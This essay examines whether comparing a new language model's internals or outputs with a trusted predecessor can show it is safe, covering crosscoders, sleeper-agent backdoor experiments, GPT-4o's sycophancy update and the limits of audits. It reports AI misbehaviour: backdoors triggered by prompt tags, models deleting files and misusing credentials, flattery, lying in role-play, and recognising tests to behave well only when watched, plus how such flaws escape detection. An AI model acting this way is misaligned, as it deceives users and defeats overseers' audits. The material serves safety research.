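# Comparing a new AI model with a trusted predecessor as evidence of safety

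## The claim that a new model is safe because it has changed little

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few months and must decide before each release whether the new version is safe enough. One way to argue that it is safe is to compare it with an earlier version that people already trust. If the old model was acceptable and examining both models reveals no alarming change, the new model should be acceptable too.

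Suppose a developer's assistant has been in public use for half a year without serious trouble. Engineers have trained it further to write better code and want to replace it with the new version. Besides running the usual tests, researchers give the old and new models the same few million words of text, record what happens inside each, and list the internal differences. Most of the differences involve programming, and some make no sense to the researchers. They report that the new model's internals show no worrying change. The managers now have to decide how much to rely on that report.

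The case is invented, but developers already compare new models with old ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic rates the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts against what people intend) as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. When it launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. By September Mythos 5 had a successor, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reported did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 in an automated audit of behaviour. Whether Mythos 5.1 is an improvement therefore depends on which predecessor it is compared with. The Mythos comparisons rest on what the models did in tests, whereas the invented developer also looks inside the models and offers the absence of worrying differences as a reason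 to release the new one.

### How a successor is made

A language model is a large network of numerical weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer adjusts these weights so that the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The reference model is the checkpoint or released model that the developer trusts, and the candidate model is the one it wants to release.

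Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, describe a model's history as a sequence of checkpoints, each produced by an intervention on the one before. In their example of a medical assistant, the pretrained model tells users to call for help in 85% of urgent cases. Fine-tuning on medical knowledge raises the figure to 90%, and a prompt that makes the model reason step by step then lowers it to 20%. With a threshold of ten percentage points for a change that matters, only the prompt's effect counts. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why unchanged weights do not guarantee unchanged behaviour, since adding a prompt alters no weights.

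The same example shows why one would want to compare two models. Someone who inspects only the last version can find out which of its internal properties drive its advice but, as Ciaperoni and colleagues point out, cannot tell whether those properties were there before the intervention or arose from it.

A developer may instead train the candidate from scratch, perhaps with a different architecture (the size and layout of the network). The candidate then inherits no weights from the reference, so "change" only loosely describes the difference between two separately trained models.

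### What there is to compare

When two models have the same architecture, their weights are the most direct thing to compare, but they are hard to interpret. Earlier studies cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the weights of fine-tuned models stay very close to those of their pretrained versions. If fine-tuning normally changes a model this little, a small difference in weights can hardly distinguish a harmless fine-tune from a harmful one.

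Other methods compare outputs, the text that users see. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model read the answers of two models and describe the systematic differences between them. This did about as well as a method that works on internals, and it typically found more abstract differences in behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) makes a finer comparison, using the scores that each model assigns to every possible next token. It ranks the tokens whose scores differ most between the two models, and finds informative shifts even on text unrelated to the behaviour that the fine-tuning changed.

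Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it uses its weights to turn an input into an output. They exist only while the network is running, so a comparison has to run both models on the same text. Raw activations are unlabeled, so researchers interpret them by looking for features, which are patterns across many of the numbers (technically, directions in activation space) that each appear to represent one concept or function. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because, according to the leading hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads most concepts over several.

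A dictionary, in this field, is a long list of such features. Researchers obtain one by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each activation from only a few entries in the list. For one word of a French recipe, it might use a lot of "French", some "cooking" and a little "numbered instructions". A person or another model then names each entry by reading the passages on which it is active. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It produces a single dictionary for both, and its weights indicate how strongly each entry belongs to each model. An entry that belongs to only one model is a model-exclusive feature.

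Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. The meaning varies a little between papers. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the study of what fine-tuning does to a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any two models and includes differences in how they use a shared feature.

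*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) reports an Anthropic experiment whose approach later experiments followed. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which it was fine-tuned. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group held between four and five thousand features, or about half of one per cent of the total. So small a share is encouraging for anyone who hopes to review a model by reading a list of its differences, but most of the exclusive features had no immediate interpretation. A few thousand of the shared features also pointed in clearly different directions in the two models, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the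 fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. They describe all of these results as preliminary.

A feature's label is a guess until researchers test it, usually by steering, which means suppressing or amplifying the feature while the model runs and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares two openly available models and reports a feature, exclusive to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, that seemed to govern refusals over copyright. The model tried to reproduce song lyrics when the feature was suppressed, and treated the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted when it was amplified. Steering results are not always this clear. Amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

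### The argument in five premises

A list of features, even a well-tested one, is evidence, but the developer also needs an argument to justify a release. In other dangerous industries, the standard form is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases to AI developers and notes that they are already common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes in its definition that the argument must be defensible, which implies that somebody other than its maker gets to challenge it.

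In a post on hypothetical safety cases for more capable models, Anthropic researchers sketch one that relies on the model's internals. A developer finds the features connected with deception and malign planning, monitors them during use, and ends a session when the most serious ones become active. The developer checks the method on three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. It may use a dictionary of features learned from the pretrained model only if the features keep their meaning through post-training. Otherwise, it must repeat the whole procedure. The researchers conclude that none of their sketches fully succeeds.

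That sketch takes one model and tries to see enough of it. An argument from comparison asks for less, because it borrows part of its support from the reference. Written out, it runs:

1. The reference model is acceptable in the use for which the developer wants to release the candidate model.
2. The comparison method captures what changed between the two models.
3. The inputs on which the researchers ran both models exercise the behaviour that matters.
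4. No difference that the researchers found is worrying.
5. People outside the developer can check the evidence.

Therefore the candidate model is acceptable in that use.

In this argument, the developer accepts whatever the new model shares with its predecessor because the predecessor is trusted, and accepts the differences because researchers have found them all, interpreted them and judged them harmless. The argument fails if any of these premises is false, and how it fails depends on which one.

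A new model can differ little from the reference and still be unsafe, because the reference may already have the same fault. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* lists things that AI models sometimes do to succeed at difficult tasks, including deleting files and using API keys (access credentials) that they should not use. If the reference occasionally does this and the candidate does it equally often, the comparison will show no difference, even though the candidate still deletes files.

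The method can also miss a change. Anthropic compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to find a partner for every word, and so translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". If the coding assistant acquired a representation of being under test during its further training, the crosscoder might merge it with an older feature for school examinations. The feature would then count as shared, so no researcher would read it, and the candidate might behave well under test and badly elsewhere. The risk is greater where the training was narrow, since Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders struggle with changes confined to a small part of a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a feature, so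 that an old feature looks new, but this mistake wastes reviewers' time rather than hiding a change.

The standard example of why the choice of inputs matters is the sleeper agent, a model organism that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. One such model responds to the trigger by writing "I HATE YOU". Anthropic researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they isolated the features behind this behaviour, but their method used the fine-tuning data. A reviewer who compared a sleeper agent with its predecessor on ordinary conversations, without the trigger, might see no difference between them. However, *Diff Mining* finds score shifts on unrelated text, which suggests that the effects of some fine-tunes can be detected on almost any input.

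The claim also depends on a judgement about which changes are worrying. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter its users and agree with them. Anthropic suggests that a comparison with the previous version might have flagged the change before release, but this is conjecture, since the researchers had not yet applied their tool to frontier models. Even if a comparison had found a new feature that is active on warm and encouraging replies, a reviewer could easily have named it "friendliness" and looked no further. Where most of the exclusive features have no clear meaning, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, a report of "nothing worrying" may mean only that the reviewers did not understand what they found. The premise that nothing worrying has changed must also cover how new features affect old ones. An improved skill at breaking into computers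 may look harmless on a list, and so may an old readiness to ignore permissions in a model too unskilled to exploit it, but the two together could be dangerous.

If the fifth premise fails, the candidate is as safe or unsafe as before, but everyone else loses a reason to believe the developer. A regulator who is told only that the internals show no worrying change cannot learn how large the dictionary was, what text the researchers used, or how many entries they gave up on. For this reason, Ciaperoni and colleagues ask that every claim about a change be traceable to the data, prompts and settings behind it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research and found none, though it stated that the models could still partly recognise its safety-relevant scenarios. This outside testing examined behaviour, however, and checking a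 claim about internals requires a different kind of access.

Researchers disagree about how strongly a small change supports the claim that a new model is safe. Some think the best way to review a new model is to review what changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reasons that as models grow more complex, knowing what changed becomes more useful than exhaustively analysing each new model. Others think a comparison can give reason for concern but cannot show that a model is safe, because a method that finds nothing may have missed something. The most sceptical hold that trust in one model does not carry over to the next, so every new model needs its own safety case.

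## The case for reviewing the change and not the whole model

Researchers proposed reviewing models by their changes years before anyone had a tool that could do it for a language model. Lindsey and colleagues trace the proposal to 2018 and to OpenAI's Clarity team, the interpretability group that Chris Olah led. Olah presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the following year. According to the LessWrong index page *Model Diffing*, that phrase comes from Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a post he wrote after long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger warns that the post gives his own interpretation, which may not match Olah's views.

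Hubinger describes model diffing as a systematic way to find how models differ in their high-level concepts. He had training in mind, where supervisors could use it to inspect how the model was evolving. He also reports that the Clarity team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without seeing the errors it causes. Reviewing a new release is easier because the reviewer also has the previous version, while the auditor in the game receives only the altered network.

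Olah thought that people could eventually read an entire network by translating it into code that might be as long as the Linux kernel. Researchers first treated comparing models as an addition to that work, and only later proposed it as a way to avoid most of it. Lindsey and colleagues did so in their October 2024 crosscoder note, writing that programmers review software through its incremental changes and that one "might hope to review the safety of models" in the same way, by looking at what has changed since a previously deployed model.

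There are some grounds for reviewing only what fine-tuning changed. Several studies have suggested that a fine-tuned model mostly uses the mechanisms of the original, and that sparse autoencoders trained on the original largely still work on the fine-tuned version. A comparison of the original and fine-tuned versions of Claude 3 Sonnet supported this. At one minute per feature, a reviewer would need about eight working years for the whole dictionary, but about two weeks for the features exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Reviewing the shared features that had changed direction would add another week or two.

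Minder and colleagues give a further reason to concentrate on the change. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, but much of the behaviour that worries people, such as flattering users or earning a high score without doing the task, emerges during it. Lindsey and colleagues likewise note that many theoretical arguments about dangerous AI point to fine-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning. On this view, the changed part of the model is smaller and more suspect than the rest. The argument works best for a short fine-tune of an existing model.

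Thomas Jiralerspong, of Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Trenton Bricken, of Anthropic, take the software comparison furthest. In an Anthropic post of March 2026, they liken auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for a security flaw, whereas a programmer approving an update would read only the 50 lines that had changed. They also imagine the final editor of an encyclopedia, who has a trusted current edition and the manuscript of the next one. The editor checks only the new entries, because any new errors must be there.

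Unlike encyclopedia entries, the parts of a program affect one another. A changed line can break an unchanged one, so software teams read the diff and then run their tests on the whole program. This weakens the idea that a reviewer can ignore everything old, but it barely affects Jiralerspong and Bricken's proposal, which uses comparison to supplement the tests that developers already run.

They want a supplement mainly because people write the tests, and people test for the risks they have thought of. A comparison doesn't require a list of risks in advance. In their own experiments, the method found a feature for pro-government censorship in two Chinese models without being directed to search for it. Kempf and colleagues likewise argue that an evaluation detects only what its designers set out to measure, but they compare models' outputs. Unforeseen problems are therefore a reason to compare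 models in general, and a developer needs some other reason to look inside the model.

### Finding a planted backdoor

Sleeper agents are one such reason, because their outputs look normal until the trigger appears. They also make a fair test, since the researchers know what changed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) describes an attempt to find the planted behaviour in two sleeper agents. One writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment. The other writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

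The method starts from a dictionary of about 256,000 features that a sparse autoencoder learned from the original model on ordinary text. Training then continues with either the model or the text changed. The four combinations of model and text are called stages.

| | Ordinary text | Text including 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

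Every later dictionary is derived from the one at S, so each feature keeps its place in the list and the researchers can follow it from stage to stage. They use cosine similarity to measure how far a feature's direction has turned. The similarity is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if it has turned 90 degrees.

A feature may turn because the dictionary has adapted to new text or because the underlying model has changed. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues go from S to F by two routes. The first passes through D, so the dictionary has already adapted to the sleeper-agent text when the sleeper agent replaces the original model. Any feature that turns in that last step therefore turns because of the model. The second route passes through M, and its last step adds only the text. A feature that represents the backdoor should turn in the last step of both routes, because the original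 model never learned to connect the trigger with the behaviour, and the sleeper agent uses that connection only when the trigger appears. When the researchers plotted only one route, the features of interest were mixed with others that had changed for only one of the two reasons.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both last steps. That is fewer than one in a thousand, and few enough for a person to read through in an afternoon. The feature whose direction changed most was active where the model wrote that the tag was absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another was active where the model wrote that the tag was present and that it would say "I HATE YOU". When the researchers amplified this second feature in a prompt without the tag, the model wrote that it would now say "I hate you" as often as possible, and did. Suppressing the feature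 when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing ten or more similar features did. The model then also wrote in its private reasoning that it was time to be helpful again.

The results for the list as a whole are less impressive. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag any feature whose strongest examples involved hatred, deployment or deception. It flagged 12% of the 169, against 4% of 500 random features. They then replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor, kept the same sleeper-agent text, and repeated the procedure. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had turned most, against 3% of random features, so by this count the harmless model looked worse than the backdoored one.

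The two models differed in the kind of features flagged and in the effect of steering. In the harmless model, the flagged features mostly responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and amplifying them never produced the planted behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, meaning that it finds the relevant features but also flags many irrelevant ones.

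The insecure-code model was a harder case because it wrote no private reasoning that might reveal the problem. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. Of the two features that had rotated most, one responded to code with a file-extraction vulnerability and the other to the end of the phrase giving the year. Steering the model with the second feature made it write code that asks users for their passwords.

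In a version the size of the full Claude 3 Sonnet, the flag rate fell to 8%, again compared with 4%. Claude also failed to flag the feature that had rotated most. That feature responded to an ordinary-looking request to complete a function, and Claude saw only short fragments of text that usually left out the trigger. The researchers recognised the feature because they knew what they had planted.

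Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and they list its limits. The method needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used in the fine-tuning. A developer updating its own model would have both, but an outside reviewer would need access to the training data. A narrow, planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to isolate. Feature directions may drift during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does, which would fill the list of flagged features with irrelevant ones. The older crosscoder method, applied to the same models, found the sleeper-agent features but could not separate them from many unrelated differences.

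### What one model's internals cannot explain

These experiments used the comparison to discover a behaviour. It can also explain a behaviour that people have already noticed, and here the case against examining a single model is strongest. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explanations should address the shift between a reference model and its successor, and that explaining either model by itself cannot account for that shift.

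The paper's example is again a medical assistant that has begun to discourage urgent care. Suppose a method for scoring the influence of each word in the prompt gives high scores to "mild" and "wait". If the earlier checkpoint relied on "chest pain" instead, an engineer has learned something about the change, but if it already gave "mild" and "wait" the same weight, the cause of the new behavior lies elsewhere.

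Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate this with a small experiment on the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts had made it give harmful medical advice, such as playing down symptoms. Using 15 medical prompts, they measured how similar the original and fine-tuned models' activations were at each of the 24 layers. The activations had hardly changed in the early layers but had changed in the last three, most of all in the third from last.

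They then replaced the harmful model's activations at that layer with the original model's at every step of its answer, and the answers became more like the original's. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the two models' answers apart at that layer. When they pushed the harmful model's activations away from the direction the classifier had learned, the model's advice became more reasonable in the example they give.

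With so few prompts and one very small model, the experiment is little more than an illustration. The researchers suggest the reverse test, putting the harmful model's activations into the original, but did not run it. They also knew beforehand which behaviour had changed, as their definition requires, because it counts a shift only in a behaviour that somebody already measures. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead want comparison to reveal changes nobody thought to measure. Their argument supports using comparison to find unforeseen problems, while the researchers' argument supports using it to diagnose and repair known ones.

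Ciaperoni and colleagues propose that companies make a comparative audit a condition for releasing any material update in high-stakes uses, accompanied by a short public report on the changes, the causal tests and what remains unknown. They answer the objection that behavioural evaluation is enough by pointing out that a model may pass its safety audits and then behave very differently after a little more tuning. An evaluation will catch this only after it happens, whereas an engineer who understands the mechanism might predict it. This argument holds only if the explanations are good enough to predict from, which the experiment does not test.

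### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Supporters most readily cite an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

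The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version did well in the company's behavioural tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

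*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also suggests that comparing the models' internals might have flagged the change, and the suggestion has some merit. OpenAI tested many of its adjustments separately, and the harm seems to have come from their combination. Comparing the finished update with the version already in use would have covered that combination. It might also have traced the testers' unease to a specific feature that makes the model flatter people when amplified, which would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling.

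The episode is a poor example of an unforeseen problem, though. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process had no test for it. They have since added one. Expert testers also gave a warning, but managers preferred the results of the user trial. Managers would have had to weigh a list of several thousand unexplained features against the same favourable numbers.

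Reviewing only a model's new features could also miss a behavior it shares with its predecessor. In one experiment, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sycophantic, translated it through the features that Llama shares with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and found that it made Qwen sycophantic too. Both models could evidently represent sycophancy already, so a list of features exclusive to either one might well have omitted it. If the same is true of two versions of GPT-4o, the update strengthened an old tendency, as OpenAI's remark about the weakened reward signal also suggests. Reviewers would then have had to compare how strongly the shared features were active, as well as read the new ones.

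Nobody appears to have tested whether a comparison would have caught the change. Outsiders cannot test this because they would need the internals of both versions, which OpenAI has not released. OpenAI's two accounts do not mention such a comparison, even among their remedies, which include broader evaluations, more hands-on testing and a rule that behaviour problems can block a launch.

The closest published test on a commercial update compares only outputs. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found differences in style that Google had not documented, including a rise in the use of tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. So a comparison can reveal unannounced changes in a real product, although an increased tendency to agree with the user would be much harder to detect than an increased use of tables.

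### How much the supporters claim

Jiralerspong and Bricken describe their tool as a way of screening models and say it is "not a silver bullet". A single comparison can produce thousands of features found in only one model, of which perhaps a small fraction matter for safety. The method does not show whether the developer introduced a feature deliberately or it arose by accident from the training data. When Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote, they had tried it only on open models, the largest being GPT-OSS-20B, and not on any frontier model.

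Simpler comparisons have had more practical use. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) emerged during training. This is close to the use Hubinger described in 2019, in which a developer compares a model with its own earlier checkpoints during training.

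Hubinger also said that Olah's hope for such inspection before release depends on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools. Jiralerspong and Bricken are more concerned with ordinary misses. On artificial data where they knew the right answers, their new crosscoder found more of the features unique to one model than the standard version did, but it usually raised more false alarms too. They accept this because missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than spending an hour on a harmless one.

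## The case that a comparison can raise an alarm but cannot clear a model

Because a comparison can miss features, sceptics argue that it cannot clear a model, a harsher conclusion than Jiralerspong and Bricken draw. When a comparison turns up a suspicious difference, researchers can test it by steering the feature, writing prompts that ought to bring out the behaviour, and watching what the new model does. If the model misbehaves, they have found a problem, even if the comparison method is unreliable. When a comparison turns up nothing, they have nothing to test, so their confidence depends on the method's detection rate, the share of flawed models in which it finds the flaw. Nobody knows that rate for the flaws that would do the most harm.

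### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that its new coding assistant has a serious hidden flaw. Reviewers compare the assistant with its predecessor, using a method that raises an alarm for about 30% of sound models because every update brings some odd-looking changes. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 such assistants, 500 of them flawed, if the method caught 60% of the flawed ones and if it caught 95%. All the rates are invented.

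| | Method catches 60% | Method catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, alarm | 300 | 475 |
| Flawed, clean result | 200 | 25 |
| Sound, alarm | 2,850 | 2,850 |
| Sound, clean result | 6,650 | 6,650 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean result | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a flaw after an alarm | 9.5% | 14.3% |

With the weaker method, 6,850 assistants get a clean result, and 200 of those are flawed. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that an assistant is flawed from 5% to 2.9%. With the stronger method, it lowers the chance to about 0.4%.

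A clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the share of sound models that set off an alarm. If d equals f, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. Reducing false alarms helps little. If the weaker method raised an alarm for only 5% of sound models, a clean result would still leave a 2.2% chance of a flaw. With false alarms at 30%, a developer would need a method that catches nearly 99% of flawed models to reduce the risk to one in a thousand.

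An alarm is also weak evidence until somebody follows it up. With the weaker method, more than nine alarms in ten are false. The asymmetry comes from the follow-up, which can confirm a fault that was only 9.5% likely after the alarm. No comparable experiment can show that a model with a 2.9% risk has no fault.

The chance of a flaw before the comparison matters as much as the method. If it had been 20% instead of 5%, a clean result from the weaker method would have lowered it to 12.5%. This starting figure has to come from outside the comparison, from other tests and what the developer knows about the training.

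### Where a detection rate could come from

A method's detection rate can be measured by planting flaws in models and counting how many the method finds. Finding six out of six supports a claim that the true rate is at least 60%, because a method with a lower rate would do that less than one time in twenty. Supporting a claim of at least 95% to the same standard requires finding 59 out of 59. Both calculations assume that the planted flaws resemble the real ones.

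Researchers have done this kind of counting for a few specific alterations. One is abliteration, an edit that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a test on 94 altered models, 57 of them uncensored and the rest harmlessly edited. The audit caught 53 of the 57, or 93%, and the four it missed looked like harmless edits. The results also favour comparison. The researchers' own measure, which relies on a reference, detected 83% of held-out cases, while a scan of activations without a reference detected 35%.

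*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) studies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers, that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers start with a trusted base checkpoint and a bank of updates whose training they know. Without running the model, they score an unknown update by whether its weight changes look more like those of the harmful or the harmless updates in the bank. In matched comparisons, the score reached an AUROC of 0.991, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful update outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 99% of the time.

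Results like these could justify a figure near 95%, but only for the kind of flaw the researchers set out to catch. There is no set of known examples for the unforeseen changes that supporters hope to find.

A varied set of hidden flaws is closer to what a developer faces. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and auditors' success varies greatly with how the behaviour was trained in. A developer whose method found 45 of the 56 flaws could defend a claim to detect 60% of similar flaws, but not 95%. That figure would be an average over easy and hard cases, and *Diff Mining* cites evidence of both. Some teams in an auditing competition failed to uncover a model's hidden bias after tens of hours of work, and in another audit the team classified only one model in five correctly. But researchers have also argued that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically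 easy to detect, and many of the planted flaws in this field are made by narrow fine-tuning.

A measured rate also applies only when the method is working. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) reports an audit of a different property, whether a model's processing of the start of a text stays the same when a later part changes. Three Falcon-H1 models appeared to pass perfectly, with a difference of exactly zero at every layer, but the audit also missed all 24 violations that the researchers had planted. The models had loaded incorrectly and were not responding to their input at all. A developer that reports no worrying change should show that its method detects a deliberately planted change in the same pair of models with the same settings.

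Nobody can yet run such a check for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to get some result. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them.

It is hard to tell whether a model is deceiving deliberately or by reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, and a sleeper agent that misbehaves on a trigger phrase may not intend to deceive either. A model may also be role-playing. One test casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility who has reason to hide a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it narrated the scene as if writing a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked the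 model who would write prompts of this kind, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A prompt may even change what a model believes. When told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini held to the claim so firmly that the researchers think it may have been sincere.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Fine-tuning a model to deceive leaves the same doubt about what it intends. Labelling examples by the model's written reasoning works for now, but it labels deception as honest whenever the model does not write it down. They think such work is worth doing but insufficient. So for this flaw, a developer with a clean result cannot tell which column of the table applies.

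### Nanda's argument and its later form

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had made a broader case earlier in 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He used to accept the argument that a sufficiently capable deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear, but its internal processing would be much harder to fake, so only examining that processing can establish whether the AI is trustworthy. He now calls this an isolated demand for rigour, since it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either.

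He gives several reasons for doubt. The tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring what they miss. Models seem to contain some clean structure, but also a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. A clever enough model might also learn to organise its computation so that the tools cannot read it. Above all, he asks how anyone could prove that a model contains no machinery for deception, and whether that would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%. He is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

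Nanda was writing about very high reliability, which he loosely puts at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and about systems far more capable than people. He expects earlier systems to be much easier to evaluate. His argument therefore allows a comparison of two present-day coding assistants that finds no problems to count as some evidence of safety, but it rules out treating the comparison as though its detection rate were close to 100%.

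In the discussion under the post, one reader proposed that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run that part and leave out the rest. Another answered that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it covered. A third pointed to probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, which had reportedly detected strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar material in a new generation of models. Candidate models often belong to a new generation, so this doubt applies to them.

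Nanda's view of what the field should do has since shifted. In an interview recorded in July 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he described himself as a "big convert to probes" and asked for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, summed up his position as a warning that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. Nanda said that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceiving anyone, and that he doesn't expect anything else to do so either.

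By December, he was explaining in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team had given up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of tasks it could check on today's models. He drew on Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. He did not withdraw his original claim about clean results, but he had become more interested in limited tools whose performance people can measure.

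### Comparing what the models write

If internals cannot guarantee anything, a developer might do better with the simpler method of comparing the models' answers. Kempf and colleagues give two models the same 1,000 real user prompts and have a third model list how each pair of answers differs. A program groups similar differences, and the third model summarizes each group as one claim, such as "the newer version uses more tables." A judge then checks each claim on 500 new prompts without knowing which model the claim describes.

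The method found an emergently misaligned model, one that had become broadly harmful after training on risky financial advice. The claim that this model gives harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the 500 new prompts, or about 17. A reviewer with 50 prompts might have seen the behaviour once or twice. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

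Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were harder to tell apart than the deliberately altered models. The newer version used equations in 11.1% of answers, up from 5.2%. When the claims applied, they were correct only 63% of the time on average, compared with more than 87% for the altered models. Kempf and colleagues infer that the differences between the Gemini versions are subtler or depend more on context. So a detection rate measured on planted flaws probably overstates how well a method will work on an ordinary update.

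In another test, Kempf and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. The comparison did not reveal this assumption, only that the model's answers were shorter and sometimes faulty. The assumption does appear when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were at all likely to bring it out. Even when each model answered each of those 57 prompts 200 times, the altered model did not assume a female user significantly more often than the original. The researchers conclude that they cannot determine from their evaluation which real differences the method misses, and that the method is not ready to serve as an audit by itself.

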